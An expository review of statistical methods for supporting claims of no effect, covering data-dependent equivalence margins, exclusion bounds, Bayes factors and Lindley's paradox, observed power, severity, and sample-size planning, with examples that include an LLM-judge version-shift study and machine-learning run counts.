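Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that in most cases researchers should report a margin calculated from the data instead of testing against a fixed one. At an error rate of 5%, this margin is an upper confidence limit that exceeds the true effect in at least 95% of studies. They accept that an equivalence test against such a margin always passes, but they consider this irrelevant because they think the limit is more useful to decision-makers than a pass or a fail.

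They give the example of a regulator who recommends how much of a food people should eat without knowing the exact concentration of a harmful substance in it. The regulator can calculate the harm to public health as if the concentration were equal to the bound. Whatever the regulator recommends, the actual harm can exceed this figure only if the true concentration is at or above the bound, which happens in at most 5% of studies. A test against one fixed margin would be enough for the regulator only if the harm depended solely on whether the concentration exceeded that margin.

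With ordinary confidence limits, the guarantee holds only if the error rate is chosen in advance. An equivalence curve shows the bound for every error rate, but if a researcher picks the most convenient point after seeing the curve, the error rate depends on the data and the guarantee no longer holds. Koobs and Koning solve this problem with e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence, zero or larger, whose average over many studies is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A value of 20 or more therefore occurs at most 5% of the time under the null hypothesis. The researcher calculates one e-value for each possible limit, against the hypothesis that the effect is at least that large. The bound for an error rate of 5% is the smallest limit whose e-value reaches 20, and for 1% it is the smallest whose e-value reaches 100.

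The freedom to choose later makes the bounds wider. For the larger example study, with a known standard deviation and e-values designed for a true difference of zero, the upper bounds are:

| Error rate | Ordinary limit, error rate fixed in advance | Limit from e-values, error rate chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.48 |

When a researcher chooses the error rate after seeing the data, the guarantee holds only on average. The actual probability that the bound is wrong, divided by the reported error rate, averages at most 1, but this ratio can be higher for some of the rates chosen. For example, if a researcher reports 5% in half of all studies and 1% in the other half, the bounds reported at 1% could be wrong 2% of the time, provided that those reported at 5% were never wrong.

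Researchers can also combine evidence easily by multiplying the e-values from independent studies. But neither a bound nor a curve shows whether an effect of 0.40 is negligible. The reader has to judge that instead of the researcher, and may be better placed to do so. Drug regulators have not taken up the idea, and the European Medicines Agency's draft guideline of November 2025 still requires a fixed margin.

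### Exclusion bounds

Researchers who did not set a margin can report the smallest one that their data would satisfy, without claiming that effects inside it are negligible. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE VERSION SHIFT*, call this an exclusion bound. They studied why language models' scores for research proposals change when a newer version of a model replaces an older one. To test whether differences in the versions' knowledge explained the change, they gave both versions the same facts about each proposal. In 128 comparisons, this narrowed the gap between the versions by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from -0.039 to 0.158. The 90% interval fitted inside a margin of 0.143, so they reported excluding effects of 0.143 or more.

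They had not chosen 0.143 as the smallest effect that matters, so readers have to compare it with their own limit. The versions' scores initially differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so shared facts could still account for almost half of the gap. The result supports the claim that shared facts do not close the gap, but it does not rule out that they narrow it.

An exclusion bound also shows when a study is weak. In a replication with 33 proposals, Zhang and Yang tested whether a short list of known defects narrowed the gap more than a mismatched list did. The estimate was close to zero, at -0.082, but the exclusion bound was 0.427. They call this result null in the main text, but in the appendix they classify such a result as inconclusive.

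### Limits too small for the data

Even a well-justified limit is of little use if the study is too imprecise to tell effects below it from effects above it. Whether the study is precise enough depends on the limit divided by the standard error. A 90% interval extends about 1.65 standard errors to each side, so it can fit inside the margin only if this ratio is greater than about 1.65. With a limit of 0.4, the ratio is 2.8 in the larger example study and 1.3 in the smaller one, so only the larger study's interval can fit. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (Hait, 2026) considers whether any other method could do better.

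Hait's result is a minimax result, which means that it finds the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve. Effects right at the limit are impossible to classify, so Hait leaves a gap around it. With a gap of one half, a method has to tell effects of at most half the limit from effects of at least one and a half times the limit. Its score is the sum of two worst-case error rates, for calling a negligible effect meaningful and for calling a meaningful effect negligible. A method that ignores the data and always gives the same answer scores 1. For large samples, no method can score below

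2 × (1 - Φ(gap × ratio))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. To prove this, Hait takes one effect from each side, as close to the limit as the gap allows. Estimates of these two effects follow two overlapping bell curves, and the formula gives the area of the overlap. No method can tell the two effects apart with a smaller total error. The full task includes this pair of effects, so it cannot be easier.

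For normally distributed data with a known standard deviation, Hait also gives the exact minimum. With a limit of 0.4 and a gap of one half, this minimum is 0.16 for the larger example study and 0.55 for the smaller one. With a limit of 0.2, it rises to 0.49 for the larger study. No test or Bayesian analysis can lower these figures, because the data do not contain the information needed to do so.

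More data help if the limit stays fixed, because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. But researchers sometimes lower the limit as their measurements improve, because they become interested in smaller effects. If the limit shrinks as fast as the standard error, the risk of a wrong conclusion never disappears. If it shrinks faster, every method eventually does no better than one that ignores the data. These results apply to a single quantity and independent observations, with a limit that does not depend on the data.

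The same ratio helps explain Tan's split verdict. A margin of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.013 give a ratio of 1.5, but a 95% interval can fit inside the margin only if the ratio is above 1.96. No estimate in that study could therefore have ruled out both harm and benefit. Ruling out both would have taken at least 1.6 times as much data, and even then the estimate would have had to be very close to zero.

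## Bayes factors in favour of a null hypothesis

An equivalence test can show that an effect is small, but not that it is exactly zero. A Bayes factor can support the claim that an effect is exactly zero, relative to a rival hypothesis. It measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than the other, and the result can favour either. Researchers don't have to name the smallest effect that matters, but they must state which effects they would expect if the null hypothesis were false. Most of the disagreement about Bayes factors is over how to specify those effects.

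### From prior odds to posterior odds

The Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis, written BF01, is a ratio:

BF01 = probability of the data under the null hypothesis ÷ probability of the data under the alternative

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is its prior probability, times the probability of the data under that hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the data. Writing this out for both hypotheses and dividing one line by the other cancels the overall probability, which leaves

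posterior odds of the null hypothesis = prior odds × BF01

The same rule applied to the cabin without bear tracks, but the Bayes factor uses the whole result, not just whether a search found something. If BF01 is 3, someone who initially gave the null hypothesis a probability of 50% should raise it to 75%, and someone who started at 10% should raise it to 25%.

By convention, a BF01 of 3 or more counts as support for the null hypothesis, and a BF01 of 1/3 or less counts as support for the alternative. Harms and Lakens get 2.95 in their worked example and conclude that they would need more data. A value near 1 means that the data hardly distinguish the hypotheses. *Replication of null results*, a reanalysis of replications in cancer biology, equates this with absence of evidence.

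### Why the alternative needs a prior distribution

The null hypothesis predicts that the observed difference will be close to zero, give or take the standard error. The hypothesis that there is an effect makes no definite prediction, because the effect could be 0.01 standard deviations or 2. One solution is to compare the null with a single effect size. For a true difference of 0.5, BF01 is 148 in the larger example study (100 people per group) and 2.7 in the smaller one (20 per group). For a true difference of 0.1, BF01 is exactly 1 in both studies, because 0.1 fits the data as well as zero does.

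Researchers can rarely name a single effect size in advance, so they use a prior distribution that gives each possible size a weight. The probability of the data under the alternative hypothesis is then the weighted average of the data's probability at each size.

*A Review of Applications of the Bayes Factor in Psychological Research* (Heck, Boehm and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how much the weights matter. In its example, 40 people each guess which of two cards hides a picture, and 26 are correct. The null hypothesis is a success rate of 50%. A believer in weak extrasensory perception might expect a rate between 50% and 60%, and the data favour this alternative over the null hypothesis by 2.8 to 1. If the alternative instead gives equal weight to every rate from 0% to 100%, the ratio falls to 1.2 to 1, because the result is unlikely under most of those rates.

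A vague alternative also makes it easier to find support for absence. If exactly 20 of the 40 had guessed correctly, BF01 would be 5.1 against the vague alternative but only 1.3 against the believer's. Rates between 50% and 60% predict 20 correct guesses almost as well as chance does, so this result would give the believer little reason to abandon the claim.

For a difference between two averages, the calculation is simple if the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero. Let *T* be its standard deviation, *s* the standard error and *z* the observed difference divided by *s*. Under the null hypothesis, the observed difference varies around zero with variance *s*². Under the alternative the true effect varies as well, so the variance is *T*² + *s*². BF01 is the height of the first bell curve at the observed difference, divided by the height of the second:

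BF01 = √(1 + *T*²/*s*²) × exp(-*z*²*T*² / (2(*T*² + *s*²)))

The square root is the value when the observed difference is exactly zero, and the exponential reduces it as the difference moves away from zero. The two example studies give:

| Standard deviation of the prior (*T*) | BF01, larger study | BF01, smaller study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 66 | 31 |

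With *T* = 0.5, only the larger study reaches the conventional threshold of 3. With *T* = 1, the smaller study reaches it too, despite its wide confidence interval. The arithmetic is correct, since a difference of 0.05 is evidence against an alternative under which effects are typically around one standard deviation. But the result is weak evidence about an effect of 0.3, and a reader who sees only "BF01 = 3.3" cannot tell. The alternative in the last row is absurd as a description of any real treatment, and 20 people per group provide strong evidence for zero simply because that alternative is so bad.

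### Jeffreys and the default test

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys developed these tests in the 1930s. Wagenmakers and Ly (2022), in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, trace them to a problem in seismology. When Jeffreys fitted a curve to the travel times of earthquake waves, the usual rule was to keep an extra term if it exceeded some arbitrary multiple of its standard error. He wanted a rule he could justify.

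Jeffreys had already worked with Dorothy Wrinch on a related problem about general laws. Under a rule of Laplace's, someone who inspects *m* of *n* objects and finds a property in all of them can assign a probability of only (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) to the claim that all *n* have it. If 1,000 of a million apple trees were inspected and all 1,000 had apples, the probability that every tree bears apples would still be only about 0.1%. Wrinch and Jeffreys concluded that an exact law must start with a definite share of the prior probability, or no realistic amount of data could make it probable. A Bayesian test treats an effect of exactly zero as such a law.

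Critics object that no effect is ever exactly zero. Jeffreys answered with the example of a breeding experiment that yields 459 plants of one type and 137 of another, where a 3:1 ratio would give 447 and 149. A geneticist would predict the next experiment from the 3:1 ratio rather than from 459:137, and would expect that prediction to be more accurate. This is a good defence where theory supplies an exact value, as in genetics, but a weaker one for a reading app, where no theory predicts a gain of exactly zero.

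Few researchers used Jeffreys's t-tests until Rouder and colleagues revived them for psychologists in 2009. The default prior in these tests for the effect size, in standard deviations, is a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal distribution but has much heavier tails. Software now usually sets its scale to 0.707, so that half of the prior probability is between -0.707 and 0.707. If the standard deviation of the outcome is known, this default gives a Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis of about 6.1 for the larger example study and 3.2 for the smaller one. Researchers who left the default unchanged could report support for the null hypothesis from a study that could not have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.4.

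In 2020 Wagenmakers and two neuroscientists argued for using such tests in neuroscience, where researchers often need to know that a brain region or a drug's pathway is *not* involved in something. They simulated an experiment in which researchers switch off a brain region in 20 rats, leave it working in 20 others, and measure how long each rat freezes on hearing a tone it has learned to fear. In one version of the data, the p-value was 0.7 and the Bayes factor favoured no reduction in freezing by 4.5 to 1. In the other, the p-value was 0.11 and the Bayes factor was almost exactly 1. Both results are non-significant, but the Bayes factors show that the first supports the absence of an effect while the second is inconclusive.

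They recommended a one-sided alternative when theory predicts the direction of an effect. In the first version of the data, the rats with the region switched off froze slightly more, against the prediction, and the two-sided Bayes factor was only 2.9. They also advised recalculating the Bayes factor with other priors and reporting it alongside p-values and an interval for the effect size.

In *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, a study of stroke patients, the data favoured the null hypothesis by more than eight to one once the analysis accounted for other damage and for age. The same analysis favoured an effect of damage to a nearby nerve tract by more than four to one, so it was able to detect at least one effect. *Behavioral markers of motor reserve* compared several measures of movement with a motor-reserve score in 50 older people. Two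 of the measures gave BF01 values of about 2.8 and 3.8, on either side of the usual threshold. The researchers treated the two results as equally weak and did not claim absence for either.

### Lindley's paradox

A Bayes factor and a significance test can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and in large samples the conflict can become extreme. Suppose that studies of different sizes all get a result exactly at the threshold of significance, with p = 0.05, and that *T* is 0.5:

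| People per group | Observed difference | BF01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.088 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.0088 | 16 |

In the bottom row, the ordinary test rejects an effect of zero while the Bayes factor favours it by 16 to 1. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox, after a 1957 paper by Dennis Lindley. Wagenmakers and Ly show that Jeffreys had derived it more than twenty years earlier and considered it a strength of his tests.

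The p-value depends only on how well the null hypothesis predicts the data, so it is the same in every row, because the result is always 1.96 standard errors from zero. The Bayes factor also depends on how well the alternative predicts the data, and those predictions get worse from row to row. With 100,000 people per group, only true differences very close to 0.0088 fit the data, and the alternative's prior puts almost all of its weight on other values.

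The data in that study are 6.8 times as likely under an effect of exactly 0.0088 as under the null hypothesis. Wagenmakers and Ly reply that nobody predicted this value. It comes from the data, and if researchers could always choose the best-fitting effect afterwards, the evidence would never favour the null hypothesis. The prior distribution penalises the alternative hypothesis for allowing so many values.

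The statistician I. J. Good made a similar point without using a prior distribution. If 51% of 16,700 coin tosses come up heads, the p-value against a fair coin is just under 0.01. But if the rival theory is that the coin lands heads 57% of the time, the same result strongly supports fairness, because 51% is much closer to 50% than to 57%.

Changing the null hypothesis from "exactly zero" to "very close to zero" does not remove the conflict between p-values and Bayes factors. Wagenmakers and Ly replace the exact zero with a narrow bell curve around zero, and find that for a fixed p-value the Bayes factor still comes to favour the null hypothesis as the sample grows. However, the Bayes factor in favour of the null can now be no larger than the alternative's standard deviation divided by the null's, which is 10 when these are 0.5 and 0.05.

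Another option, which Maurice Bartlett suggested in 1957, is to narrow the prior as the sample grows, on the grounds that people who plan large studies expect small effects. But BF01 then has an upper limit too. If the ratio of *T* to the standard error were always the same as in the larger example study with *T* = 0.5, BF01 could not exceed 3.7 at any sample size.

The opposite extreme is a prior that spreads its weight evenly over an infinite range, which statisticians call improper. As *T* grows without limit, so does BF01, whatever the data, even though such a prior may seem the most neutral choice. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) treats this difficulty as a problem within Bayesian statistics, not only as a disagreement with significance tests.

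The bottom row of the table is less of a problem for an absence claim than it looks, because an equivalence test would show that the difference, though probably real, is far too small to matter. The Bayes factor is misleading only if a reader takes "16 to 1 for the null hypothesis" to mean that a difference of 0.0088 is unlikely.

### Why evidence for a true null hypothesis grows slowly

If the true effect is zero, *z* stays small however large the study is, so the exponential in the formula for BF01 hardly changes. Only the square-root factor grows, roughly in proportion to *T*/*s* and therefore to the square root of the sample size. If there is a real effect, *z*² grows in proportion to the sample size, and BF01 falls towards zero exponentially fast.

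Supporting a null hypothesis takes far more data than supporting an effect. With *T* = 0.5, a study that observes a difference of exactly 0.5 needs about 62 people per group to favour an effect by 10 to 1, and 103 to favour it by 100 to 1. A study that observes a difference of exactly zero needs about 790 per group to favour the null by 10 to 1, and 80,000 to favour it by 100 to 1.

A bell-curve prior centred on zero gives the most weight to effects near zero, which predict almost the same data as the null hypothesis. *Uniformly most powerful Bayesian tests* (2013) concludes that this makes many standard Bayesian tests only marginally better than ordinary significance tests at summarizing evidence for a null hypothesis.

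A non-local prior avoids the overlap by giving zero weight to an effect of zero and very little to effects close by. The simplest version multiplies the normal curve by the square of the effect size, which produces a peak on each side of zero. With the peaks at -0.5 and 0.5, a study that observes a difference of exactly zero needs only about 59 people per group for a BF01 of 10 and 329 for 100. *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) also studies inverse-moment priors, whose weight drops even faster as the effect approaches zero. With these priors, evidence for a true null hypothesis grows exponentially in the square root of the sample size, which is still slower than the growth of evidence for a true effect.

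The prior that speeds up support for the null can also favour it wrongly when the true effect is small. With the two-humped prior, the larger example study gives a BF01 of 17. If that study had observed a difference of 0.2, the Bayes factor would still favour zero by 3 to 1, even though those data would be 2.7 times as likely under a true difference of 0.2 as under zero. *Testing Un-Separated Hypotheses by Estimating a Distance* (2013) reports the same fault in a simulation, where a test with a non-local prior kept selecting the null hypothesis although the true value was a reasonable distance away. A researcher who uses such a prior has in effect decided that small effects are not part of the alternative, and should be able to defend that decision as they would an equivalence margin.

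### Intervals instead of an exact zero

Bayesian methods can also test the claim that an effect is negligible. An interval-null Bayes factor compares the null hypothesis that the effect lies inside a margin with the alternative that it lies outside. One way to calculate it is to choose a single prior for the effect, then divide the posterior odds that the effect is inside the margin by the prior odds. Heck and colleagues list such interval hypotheses among the main uses of Bayes factors in psychology, and *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* applies Bayes factors to clinical trials.

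A rival method does without the Bayes factor. The researcher calculates a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the effect with 95% probability given the prior and the data, and claims equivalence if the whole interval lies within the margin. Its users call the margin a region of practical equivalence, or ROPE. With a margin of 0.4 and a normal prior with *T* = 0.5, the example studies give:

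| | Larger study | Smaller study |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the difference is inside the margin | 99.5% | 86% |
| Interval-null Bayes factor | 140 | 4.6 |
| 95% credible interval | -0.22 to 0.31 | -0.49 to 0.56 |

The larger study meets both standards. The smaller study has a Bayes factor above 3, but its credible interval extends past the margin on both sides, as its confidence interval did in the equivalence test.

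The two methods diverge because the Bayes factor measures how much the data change the odds that the difference is inside the margin. With *T* = 1, the smaller study's Bayes factor rises from 4.6 to 9.5, although the probability that the difference is inside the margin falls from 86% to 81%. The wider prior put that probability at only 31% before the data, compared with 58% for the narrower one, so the data raised it by more. Someone deciding whether to act on the result should use the probability after the data, 81%.

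The prior also affects the credible interval, but in the opposite direction. With *T* = 0.2, the smaller study's interval shrinks to between -0.32 and 0.35, which fits inside the margin. It would have met this criterion without any data, since 95% of that prior already lies between -0.39 and 0.39. A wider prior makes it easier to find support for an exact zero but harder to fit a credible interval inside a margin, so no single prior is cautious for both methods.

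Testing an interval solves the problem of slow growth. When the true effect is well inside the margin, effects outside the margin all come to predict the data badly as the sample grows, and the evidence for the null grows exponentially.

### The dispute over defaults

Simonsohn (2015) criticises the default Bayesian t-test in *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects*. He describes the test as a choice between an effect of zero and one that is "biggish", so it tends to classify a small effect as zero. In his simulations, it made this error about five times as often for small effects as for large ones. His real example is a Facebook experiment in which people who saw pictures of friends who had voted became 0.39% more likely to vote, an increase that could matter in a close election. The effect was significant (p = 0.02), but the default test favoured the null hypothesis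 by 35 to 1.

Simonsohn also objects to the phrase "the data support the null" because the data support the null only relative to one mathematically convenient alternative, which few researchers believe in or care about.

Simonsohn printed the reactions of three Bayesians. Andrew Gelman agreed entirely, but pointed out that one can do Bayesian statistics for a lifetime without calculating a Bayes factor. Jeff Rouder replied that a fair comparison of methods has to allow for researchers not knowing whether there is an effect, and stressed the importance of testing specific predictions. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers compared the default test to a flower with a thorn in a desert, and invited critics to plant their own. Rouder and colleagues had told researchers to adjust the scale of the prior when they knew something about the likely effect, but Simonsohn complains that most researchers never do.

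Schimmack argues in *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* that the default priors statisticians call "objective" only follow a general convention, like the 0.05 threshold for p-values, and that giving the null hypothesis a prior probability of 50% is not neutral. One could as easily put half of the probability on an effect of exactly 0.10, and no evidence shows that half of the effects psychologists study are exactly zero.

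He mainly criticises a method for combining studies that averages over models with and without an effect. If the true average effect is 0.20, the estimate might shrink to 0.10 because the prior favours small effects, and then to 0.05 because the method averages it with models that fix the effect at zero. He adds that when effects vary between studies, an average of zero may only mean that benefits and harms cancel. The objection to the 50% prior probability applies to posterior probabilities and averaged estimates, but not to the Bayes factor, which does not depend on the prior odds.

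Defenders answer that critics call a prior too wide only after seeing a small effect. Wagenmakers and Ly argue that if that complaint were always allowed, no data could support a null hypothesis. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* adds that the calculation gives neither hypothesis a special status and favours whichever one better predicted the data.

The answer works for a prior that somebody chose in advance for a reason, but it is less convincing for a default prior, which nobody chose with the Facebook experiment in mind. Anyone familiar with attempts to raise turnout would have expected an effect of a few percentage points at most, and could have said so beforehand.

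### Reporting the whole curve

Johnson, Pramanik and Shudde (2023), in *Bayes factor functions for reporting outcomes of hypothesis tests*, proposed a way to avoid choosing one default. Researchers calculate the Bayes factor for a whole series of alternatives, each with a non-local prior that peaks at a different effect size, and report the results as a curve. For the example studies and the two-humped prior, three points on the curve are:

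| Effect size at which the prior peaks | BF01, larger study | BF01, smaller study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 59 | 8.4 |

The smaller study gives fair evidence against effects of around 0.8, which roughly agrees with its confidence interval, but almost none against effects of around 0.2. A school district that cares about a gain of 0.2 can see from the row for that effect size that even the larger study's Bayes factor is below 3.

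Datta and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to inverse-moment priors. In one example, a study of 100 people finds an average one standard error above zero. The data favour zero by more than about 20 to 1 over priors that peak above 0.32, and by at least about 150 to 1 over those that peak above 0.50. As the peak moves towards zero, the Bayes factor always approaches 1, because the two hypotheses become the same. A curve of these Bayes factors can therefore support an exact zero only against effects of at least a certain size. In this respect it resembles the equivalence curves of Koobs and Koning, but it has no error rate.

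Researchers still have to choose the shape of the prior, and Datta and colleagues also warn against multiplying Bayes factors from separate studies of the same effect. Suppose five studies with 20 people per group each find a difference of 0.05. With *T* = 1, each has a BF01 of 3.3, and the product is about 380. Together the five contain exactly the same information as the larger example study, whose BF01 is 6.7. The product is too large because each calculation starts again from the wide prior, as if the earlier studies had not already made large effects improbable.

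## Statistical power and searches that find nothing

Equivalence tests and Bayes factors need data, but researchers can calculate power before a study begins. In an ordinary test at the 0.05 level, the larger example study (100 people per group) had about 80% power to detect a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and the smaller one (20 per group) had about 23%. If the true difference were 0.4, the chance of a non-significant result would therefore be about 20% in the larger study and 77% in the smaller one.

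In 1988 Jacob Cohen turned this into a rule for supporting absence. *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog Error Statistics, quotes it at length. Cohen's rule works like the power approach that Schuirmann criticised, except that researchers secure the power in advance by recruiting enough people. The error rate of a conclusion of absence is one minus the power, so the larger example study would support "less than 0.4" with an error rate of about 20%. Jerzy Neyman, a founder of the theory of hypothesis testing, was stricter. According to Mayo and Spanos (2006), he wanted a power of about 0.95 before treating a failure to reject the null as confirming anything.

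### Power calculated from the observed result

Cohen's rule uses an effect size that researchers choose for its importance. Many researchers instead calculate the power to detect the difference they happened to observe, treating it as the true one. This is called observed power, and software such as SPSS reports it. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations after a non-significant result, and two of the journals asked authors for them. Colegrave and Ruxton (2003) describe a common belief among biologists that a non-significant result with high power strongly supports the null hypothesis.

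Observed power cannot help to interpret a result because it is only another way of writing the p-value. Both depend on a single number, the observed difference divided by its standard error. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with a known standard deviation, they correspond as follows:

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.30 | 18% |
| 0.72 (larger example study) | 6% |
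| 0.88 (smaller example study) | 5% |

If the true difference is exactly at the threshold of significance, about half of studies will observe a difference above it and half below, which explains the 50% in the first row. Below the threshold, observed power is lower, so except with a few unusual tests, a result cannot be non-significant "despite high observed power". Observed power is low for both example studies, even though the larger one had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4.

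Hoenig and Heisey point out a worse problem, which they call the power approach paradox. Observed power rises as the p-value falls, so if someone compares two non-significant studies and takes the one with higher observed power as better evidence for the null hypothesis, they will choose the study whose data fit the null hypothesis less well.

Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts this criticism for a single test but argues against citing it to reject every power calculation that uses observed effect sizes. In the book chapter *Power and Severity* (2018), Mayo calls observed power "shpower" to distinguish it from power for an effect chosen on other grounds, and complains that critics often reject both.

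Hoenig and Heisey did reject both. They imagine two studies with the same estimated effect, one more precise than the other. The more precise study has the lower p-value, so it is stronger evidence against an effect of zero. Yet it also has more power to detect any given effect, so under a power analysis it counts as the stronger evidence of absence. They consider this nonsensical, but the example studies fit this description, and the power analysis is right about them. The larger study has the lower p-value, 0.72 against 0.88, yet only it passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.4. These results are compatible because the p-value concerns an effect of exactly zero, while the power analysis concerns effects of 0.4 or more.

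Their other objection is stronger. Power for a fixed effect does not depend on the estimate, so it can appear to exclude effects that are compatible with the data. In their example, the estimate is 2 and the standard error is 1.0255, so the result just misses significance. The test had 97% power to detect an effect of 4, so Cohen's rule would exclude that effect. But the 95% confidence interval, from -0.01 to 4.01, includes 4.

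### High power and a misleading null result

A study with high power can still give a non-significant result that fits a real effect better than no effect. Greenland (2012), in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, constructs a trial in which 48 of 1,000 patients on a new treatment have an adverse event, compared with 32 of 1,000 on a placebo. The relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) is 1.5. The p-value for the hypothesis of no increase in risk is 0.07, and the trial had more than 85% power to detect a doubling of the risk. A company could report this as a non-significant result from a powerful trial, even though the data are 2.3 times as probable if the treatment doubles the risk as if it has no effect.

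According to the reply on Error Statistics, a power analysis can support only the claim that the effect is smaller than the one the study had high power to detect, never the claim that there is no effect. In Greenland's trial, the claim would be that the risk less than doubles. The data give that some support, since about 90% of such trials would find a ratio above 1.5 if the risk doubled. They don't support the claim that the treatment is harmless. The disagreement disappears once the claim includes this upper limit on the effect, but the people Greenland was criticising had left it out.

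Power also gives analysts more freedom than a p-value or a confidence interval does, because they must choose both an effect size and a background rate. Greenland encountered this while serving as an expert witness for the plaintiffs in litigation over suicidal behaviour and the epilepsy drug gabapentin. An expert for the defence calculated that trials with 4,932 patients had 80% power to detect a relative risk of 3.18, assuming that 0.22% of untreated patients would have a suicidal event. That rate came from trials of many epilepsy drugs. In the gabapentin trials themselves, one of the 2,029 patients given placebo had an event, or 0.05%.

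The expert had also started with 80% power and then calculated the relative risk that would give it, 3.18. The plaintiffs had not claimed that the risk tripled, and courts often use a relative risk of 2 as a guideline. For a relative risk of 2, Greenland puts the power at under 25% with the expert's background rate and under 10% with the observed rate. The trials recorded three events in total, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.11 to 41, so the trials contained almost no information about the question.

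Greenland concludes that power is useful only for planning, and that analysts should report the p-value for whichever alternative hypothesis matters instead of power. Each of the two one-sided tests in an equivalence test produces such a p-value.

### Severity

Mayo and Spanos keep the logic of power analysis but replace the threshold of significance with the actual result. After a non-significant result, the severity of the claim "the effect is no larger than *L*" is

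the probability of a larger estimate than the observed one, if the true effect were *L*

If this probability is high, an effect of *L* would almost certainly have produced a larger estimate, so the data support the claim. Power asks only how often the estimate would have passed the threshold of significance, and therefore treats a result just below the threshold in the same way as one near zero. The example studies show the difference:

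| Claim about the true difference | Power, larger study | Severity, larger study | Power, smaller study | Severity, smaller study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 0.2 | 29% | 85% | 9% | 68% |
| No more than 0.4 | 80% | 99% | 23% | 86% |
| No more than 0.7 | over 99% | over 99% | 58% | 98% |

When a result is non-significant, the observed estimate is below the threshold, so severity is at least as high as power. This makes power a cautious substitute for severity. Mayo and Spanos give an example where it is too cautious. A test has only 17% power to detect an increase of 0.2 over a baseline of 12, but the observed average is 11.8, one standard error below the baseline. If the true average were 12.2, 97.7% of samples would have had a higher average than the one observed.

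They also apply severity to an over-optimistic analyst, Ms Rosy, who observes an average of 12.3 in the same test. The result is not significant, and she infers that the true average is at most 12.1. The severity of her claim is 16%.

For a claim of this kind, severity is one minus the p-value of the upper half of an equivalence test. The 99% and 86% in the table come from subtracting the earlier tests' p-values of 0.007 and 0.14 from one. Severity therefore adds no new evidence, but a list of limits and their severities shows readers which claims the data support and which they don't, without anyone having to choose a margin beforehand.

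Glymour's *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* (2026) objects that severity does not converge as studies grow. If the true effect is exactly *L*, so that the claim "no more than *L*" is only just true, the claim's severity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, whatever the sample size. A researcher who always requires 95% severity will therefore accept the claim in 5% of such studies, unless the requirement becomes stricter as the sample grows. The objection is correct, but it applies to any test with a fixed 5% error rate. If the true effect is below *L*, severity does approach 100% as the sample grows.

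### How many people an equivalence test needs

Power is most useful before a study, for choosing the sample size. Researchers who hope to support a claim of absence need to calculate the power of the equivalence test, which is the probability that the test will pass when the true effect is zero or very small.

The test passes when the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin, so the estimate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors away from each limit. Suppose that the true effect is zero. The estimate then falls within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time, with 10% of studies missing on each side. For 80% power, the margin must therefore be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors wide on each side. Since the standard error is √(2/*n*) when the standard deviation is 1, this gives

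*n* per group = 2 × 2.927² ÷ margin²

or about 108 people per group for a margin of 0.4 and 429 for a margin of 0.2. Halving the margin always quadruples the sample.

The larger example study, with 100 people per group, had about a 76% chance of passing at a margin of 0.4 if the true difference was zero. That chance drops to about 65% if the true difference was 0.1 and 40% if it was 0.2. Researchers who suspect that an effect is small rather than absent should plan for more people than the formula gives. A test in one direction needs fewer people, because only one limit can cause a failure. The school district, which wants to rule out a gain of 0.2 from its reading app, would need about 310 pupils per group.

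These calculations are unreliable when their inputs are wrong. Some journals agree to publish a study before its results are known if a calculation shows at least 80% or 90% power. Campbell and Gustafson (2017), in *Conditional Equivalence Testing*, warn that researchers often adjust the effect they expect until the required sample size is feasible, which is known as the "sample size samba". Even honest researchers tend to expect too large an effect, because published effects are often overestimates, and many studies then recruit fewer people than planned. Campbell and Gustafson suggest that journals instead judge the finished study, using an equivalence test whenever the ordinary test is not significant.

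### More runs, not more test items

The *n* in the formula counts independent units. If the researchers in the smaller example study gave each of their 40 people a hundred questionnaires instead of one, they would know each person's mood very precisely, but they would still have only 20 people per group.

The same problem affects comparisons of methods for training AI models. Training begins from random numbers, so the same method produces a somewhat different model each time. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, treat each complete training run as one unit. For *n* runs per method, each scored on its own sample of test items, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

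√(2 × (variance between runs + variance from test items) ÷ *n*)

if both methods vary equally. More test items shrink only the second variance, while more runs shrink both.

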